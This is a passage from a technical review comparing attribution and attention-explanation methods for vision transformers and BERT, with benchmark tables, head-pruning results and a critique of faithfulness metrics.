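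- Box sensitivity blurs 100 randomly placed squares per image and correlates the total attribution inside each square with the change in the logit. Brocki and colleagues repeat this for squares of different sizes and take the area under the resulting curve.
- Class sensitivity repeats both tests with a map for another object in the same picture and subtracts the result from the score for the correct map.
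- Compactness is the share of pixels whose score is at most 5% of the map's maximum.

Higher is better on all of them. The last two columns show the 2021 gradient-times-attention method of Chefer and colleagues, which needs no integral, and raw attention.

| Measure | Plain CDAM | Integrated CDAM | Smooth CDAM | Chefer, 2021 | Raw attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, several objects | 632 | 669 | 827 | 643 | 393 |
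| Fidelity, random images | 623 | 753 | 890 | 957 | 771 |
| Box sensitivity, several objects | 12.2 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Box sensitivity, random images | 11.3 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Class sensitivity by fidelity | 739 | 708 | 823 | 293 | 0 |
| Class sensitivity by boxes | 14.6 | 14.8 | 13.4 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| Compactness | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Integration raised fidelity by 6% on images with several objects and by 21% on random images. Adding noise raised it by 31% and 43%, respectively, with the same number of gradients. For ranking pixels, averaging near the actual tokens therefore worked better than averaging along a path from zero. However, Smooth CDAM had one advantage because Brocki and colleagues tuned its noise level on 200 validation images, whereas Integrated CDAM simply used a zero baseline.

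Integrated CDAM did best on box sensitivity in both sets of images. This fits the purpose of the integral, because the box test compares the sum of the attributions with the effect of a large change, so their sizes matter as well as their order. Completeness also relates a sum to the effect of a large change, though that change is from zero tokens to the actual ones. Fidelity uses only the ranking, so getting the sizes right doesn't help.

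Integration hardly changed class sensitivity, lowering it by 4% on the fidelity version and raising it by 1% on the box version. This agrees with the derivation, which located the class in the classifier's weights instead of the average. The fidelity version fell because integration raised the score of the wrong-class map by 68 points and that of the correct map by only 37. The wrong-class score, which is fidelity minus class sensitivity, is −107 for plain CDAM, −39 for Integrated CDAM and 4 for Smooth CDAM. A negative score means that the ranking is partly reversed, because evidence for one object counts against the other.

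On random images, raw attention scored 771 on fidelity, above both plain and Integrated CDAM, even though it ignores the class. Most of these images presumably show one main object, and a map that outlines it well can score well without class information. On images with several objects, raw attention fell to 393, the lowest of the five scores. Whether a class gradient helps, integrated or not, therefore depends heavily on the test images.

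Brocki and colleagues also tested ordinary pixel attributions. IG had a fidelity of 574 on images with several objects, against 439 for input times plain gradient, and a box sensitivity of 7.6, against 3.5. The integral helped more at the pixel level than in the last block, as one would expect if gradients pick up noise and saturation in every layer they pass through.

Their tables give no uncertainty either, so differences like the one between 14.6 and 14.8 mean little. They advise trying plain CDAM first, because the other two variants require many maps instead of one, and using Smooth CDAM if only fidelity matters. They don't recommend the integrated variant for any particular use.

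### Pruning attention heads in BERT

Hao and colleagues tested AttAttr by removing attention heads from BERT. If the attributions identify the heads that matter, the network should stay accurate when only those remain. They used 200 held-out examples to compute an importance score for each of the 144 heads, then removed the lowest-scoring heads first and measured accuracy.

They mainly compared AttAttr with a Taylor score, which multiplies attention by a single gradient. On MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the network kept about 60% accuracy with only 10% of its heads, chosen by AttAttr. With the same share chosen by the Taylor score, it kept about 40%, little better than the one-third expected from guessing among three labels.

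A gap of 20 points sounds like strong evidence for the integral, but the two scores also differ in other ways. Averaging over the examples $x$, they are

$$I_h^{\text{AttAttr}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{i,j}\,\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)_{ij}\Big], \qquad I_h^{\text{Taylor}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left|A_h^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L(x)}{\partial A_h}\right|,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss, the quantity that training minimises. AttAttr takes the largest single entry for a head. The Taylor score adds up all the entries and then takes the absolute value. Suppose a head has one connection that contributes 3 and another that contributes −3. Its Taylor score is 0 and its AttAttr score is 3, even if the network is linear and the integral changes nothing.

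AttAttr also differentiates the probability of the correct label, while the Taylor score differentiates the loss. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the probability divided by $-p$. The Taylor score therefore gives more weight to examples where the network assigns the correct label a low probability. A fair test of the integral would replace the integrated gradient in the AttAttr formula with a plain gradient and keep the maximum and the probability.

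The advantage was also not general. Hao and colleagues plot results for four datasets and describe AttAttr overall as "competitive" with the Taylor score. The 60% and 40% are approximate values from one point on one of these curves, where almost all the heads have been removed. AttAttr did much better than a baseline that scores each head by how much accuracy falls when only that head is removed, but that baseline uses no gradient.

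Another pruning test compared attribution with average attention. Removing the two heads with the highest attributions in every layer made accuracy collapse, while removing the heads with the highest attention had a much weaker effect. Like the elephant and zebra example, this result supports using gradients to weight attention, but a plain gradient might have produced the same result.

Hao and colleagues also used the strongest attributions to find word patterns that fool the network. Adding one such pattern to the first sentence lowered accuracy on MNLI's "entailment" examples from 82.87% to 0.8%. AttAttr therefore finds connections that matter to the network, but Hao and colleagues report no comparable attack built from a plain gradient, so this doesn't show that the integral is necessary.

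### A benchmark from August 2026

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images on a convolutional network and seven vision transformers of different designs. They had no method of their own to promote. The benchmark includes IG on pixels but not TAM, AttAttr or CDAM, so it provides evidence about the integral in general but only indirect evidence about its use on attention maps.

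The table shows results for ViT-B/16. The pointing game measures how often the highest point of the map falls inside a box around the object, and a random point would score about 0.61. Maximum sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. The faithfulness estimate compares attributions with the change in the model's output as pixels are removed step by step. The times are averages over the networks on which each method runs. GradientSHAP is related to IG and samples random points between baselines and the image.

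| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 2.69 | −0.050 | 32 |
| Input × gradient | 0.64 | 3.29 | −0.083 | 22 |
| IG | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0.016 | 480 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.70 | 1.42 | 0.025 | 33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.034 | 21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.013 | 27 |
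| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 | −0.120 | 41 |

Input times gradient is the right comparison for IG, because both multiply by the input. On this network, integration reduced the sensitivity to small changes by two thirds but did not improve the pointing game score. IG shared tenth place among the 13 methods in the pointing game, barely beating a random point. IG ranked sixth on maximum sensitivity and fourth on the faithfulness estimate.

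IG was more stable than input times gradient on six of the eight networks. It did better in the pointing game on five, tied on ViT-B/16 and did slightly worse on two. The largest gains came on two versions of EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation. IG scored 0.90 on both, against 0.74 and 0.64 for input times gradient. However, results on one network are weak evidence about results on another. Nishankar and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.35 between the methods' rankings on different networks.

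IG took about 22 times as long as input times gradient. These timings are only a rough guide, since SmoothGrad took less time than a single plain gradient even though it averages many gradients. Still, IG took more than ten times as long as any other gradient method.

Nishankar and colleagues tested whether the differences between methods were statistically significant, which the papers on TAM and CDAM did not. In the pointing game, SmoothGrad ranked significantly above the plain gradient and input times gradient, but not significantly above IG. With eight networks, two methods' average ranks must differ by more than five, out of eleven, to be significantly different, so the test would miss most moderate effects of integration.

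### Good maps from a single gradient

In the CDAM benchmark, the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues, which doesn't use the integral, had the highest fidelity of all ten methods on random images, scoring 957 against 753 for Integrated CDAM. However, it did much worse on class sensitivity.

LeGrad uses the gradient itself as the map and averages it over layers. Bousselham and colleagues tested its segmentation of ImageNet photographs with a ViT-B/16 trained on images and captions. LeGrad reached an mIoU of 58.66, compared with 47.47 for the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues and 44.50 for Grad-CAM. When they masked pixels instead, LeGrad beat the other attention-based and gradient-based methods tested and roughly matched TextSpan, which compares internal features with a text description and uses no gradients. LeGrad also processed 96 images per second, compared with 21 for the 2021 method.

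LeGrad's score of 58.66 is close to TAM's 58.54 only by coincidence. Bousselham and colleagues used a differently trained network and a threshold of 50% instead of 30%. Such choices matter a lot, since Rollout scored 57.17 in the TAM paper and 40.64 in theirs. Their segmentation tables include no method with an integral, so the tables show that a map can be good without one, but they don't show that LeGrad is better than TAM.

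The May 2026 paper by Cui and colleagues names both TAM and DIX, the method that integrates a combination of attention and gradient, but gives no scores for either, so it doesn't settle this question. Perturbation tests take a lot of computation, so Cui and colleagues ran them only against the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues, which is closest to their own.

For that test they combined each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a picture of a zebra, so every image contained a second class. Their method keeps negative gradients, which the 2021 method drops. The two methods did about equally well when the most important patches were removed first. When the least important were removed first, keeping negative gradients was clearly better, because it removed the zebra first and the network then recognised the other object more often than before. The usual ReLU thus discards useful information,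 but nobody seems to have scored a TAM without the ReLU, either with or without the integral.

### What the scores can show

Nearly all of these results depend on masking pixels or comparing maps with outlines. Both approaches have known faults, some of which are directly relevant to methods that use an integral.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that altering pixels creates unnatural images, which can themselves change the output. Brocki and colleagues blur pixels instead of blacking them out to reduce this effect, but their results suggest that it remains. Pixel-level IG had the best score of all ten methods when they blurred the most important pixels first. When they blurred the least important first, it scored 802, worse than raw attention's 846. A map that had found the evidence should do well in both tests. Brocki and colleagues warn that a good score in the first test can come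 from triggering such artefacts, so they prefer the difference between the two tests' curves.

This objection applies less to TAM's ablation, because averaging improved the scores whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. The improvement was larger when the least important pixels were removed first.

Some masking tests also have trouble detecting differences between methods. Nishankar and colleagues computed a faithfulness correlation, which changes 224 features at a time and correlates their total attribution with the change in output. The average scores for all methods on all networks were between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores varied by about 0.23 from image to image. The differences between methods were not statistically significant ($p = 0.57$).

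I don't think this shows that the methods are equally faithful. Each change touches less than half a percent of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and the surrounding pixels may still show the same thing. Brocki and colleagues saw correlations below 0.1 for every method when they masked scattered pixels, so they switched to masking boxes. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which particularly handicaps signed methods such as IG. If removing one pixel lowers the output by 2 and removing another raises it by 2, IG can correctly give them 2 and −2, but the absolute values are both 2 and no longer predict which way the output moves.

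*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) raised the broader complaint that it is hard to tell advanced methods from a random map using the usual measures. It proposes comparing groups of pixels in pairs to check whether the group with the higher attribution also has the larger effect on the output. Unlike deletion and insertion, this test uses the sizes of the attributions. It still relies on masking, so the problem of unfamiliar images remains. Nishankar and colleagues suggest using masks that keep images realistic, or synthetic images in which the experimenter controls what determines the class.

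Scoring a map by its overlap with an object avoids masking, but it doesn't measure whether the map shows what the network relied on. Suppose a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them. A faithful map would highlight the water and score lower than a misleading map that outlined the boat. TAM's integral brings its largest gains on this kind of measure. These gains show that averaging makes the maps fuller and better aligned with objects, but they are evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the network relies on the whole object.

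The pointing game can overstate even how well a method locates an object, because a large object in the middle of the picture is easy to hit with one point. On Swin-B, another vision transformer, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game, but Nishankar and colleagues found that only 0.51 of the map's total weight fell inside the object's exact outline. They did not report this stricter score for IG.

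Masking tests can also miss noise. Cui and colleagues call them a crude indicator because a map can give the background positive values without scoring worse, as long as those values stay below the ones on the object. Masking the most important pixels first removes the object before the background whether or not the background is noisy, so an integral that cleaned up the background would not score better.

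Cui and colleagues' own paper contains a different kind of check, which uses neither masking nor outlines. The network classified a photograph labelled "kite" (the bird of prey) as a bald eagle. They made a map that contrasts the two classes, and it marked the eagle's white head as evidence for "kite". They then looked through the training images for "kite" and found many bald eagles among them, so the map had led them to a fault in the data that they could confirm independently. The same kind of test could compare TAM with one gradient and with twenty on networks whose faults are already known.
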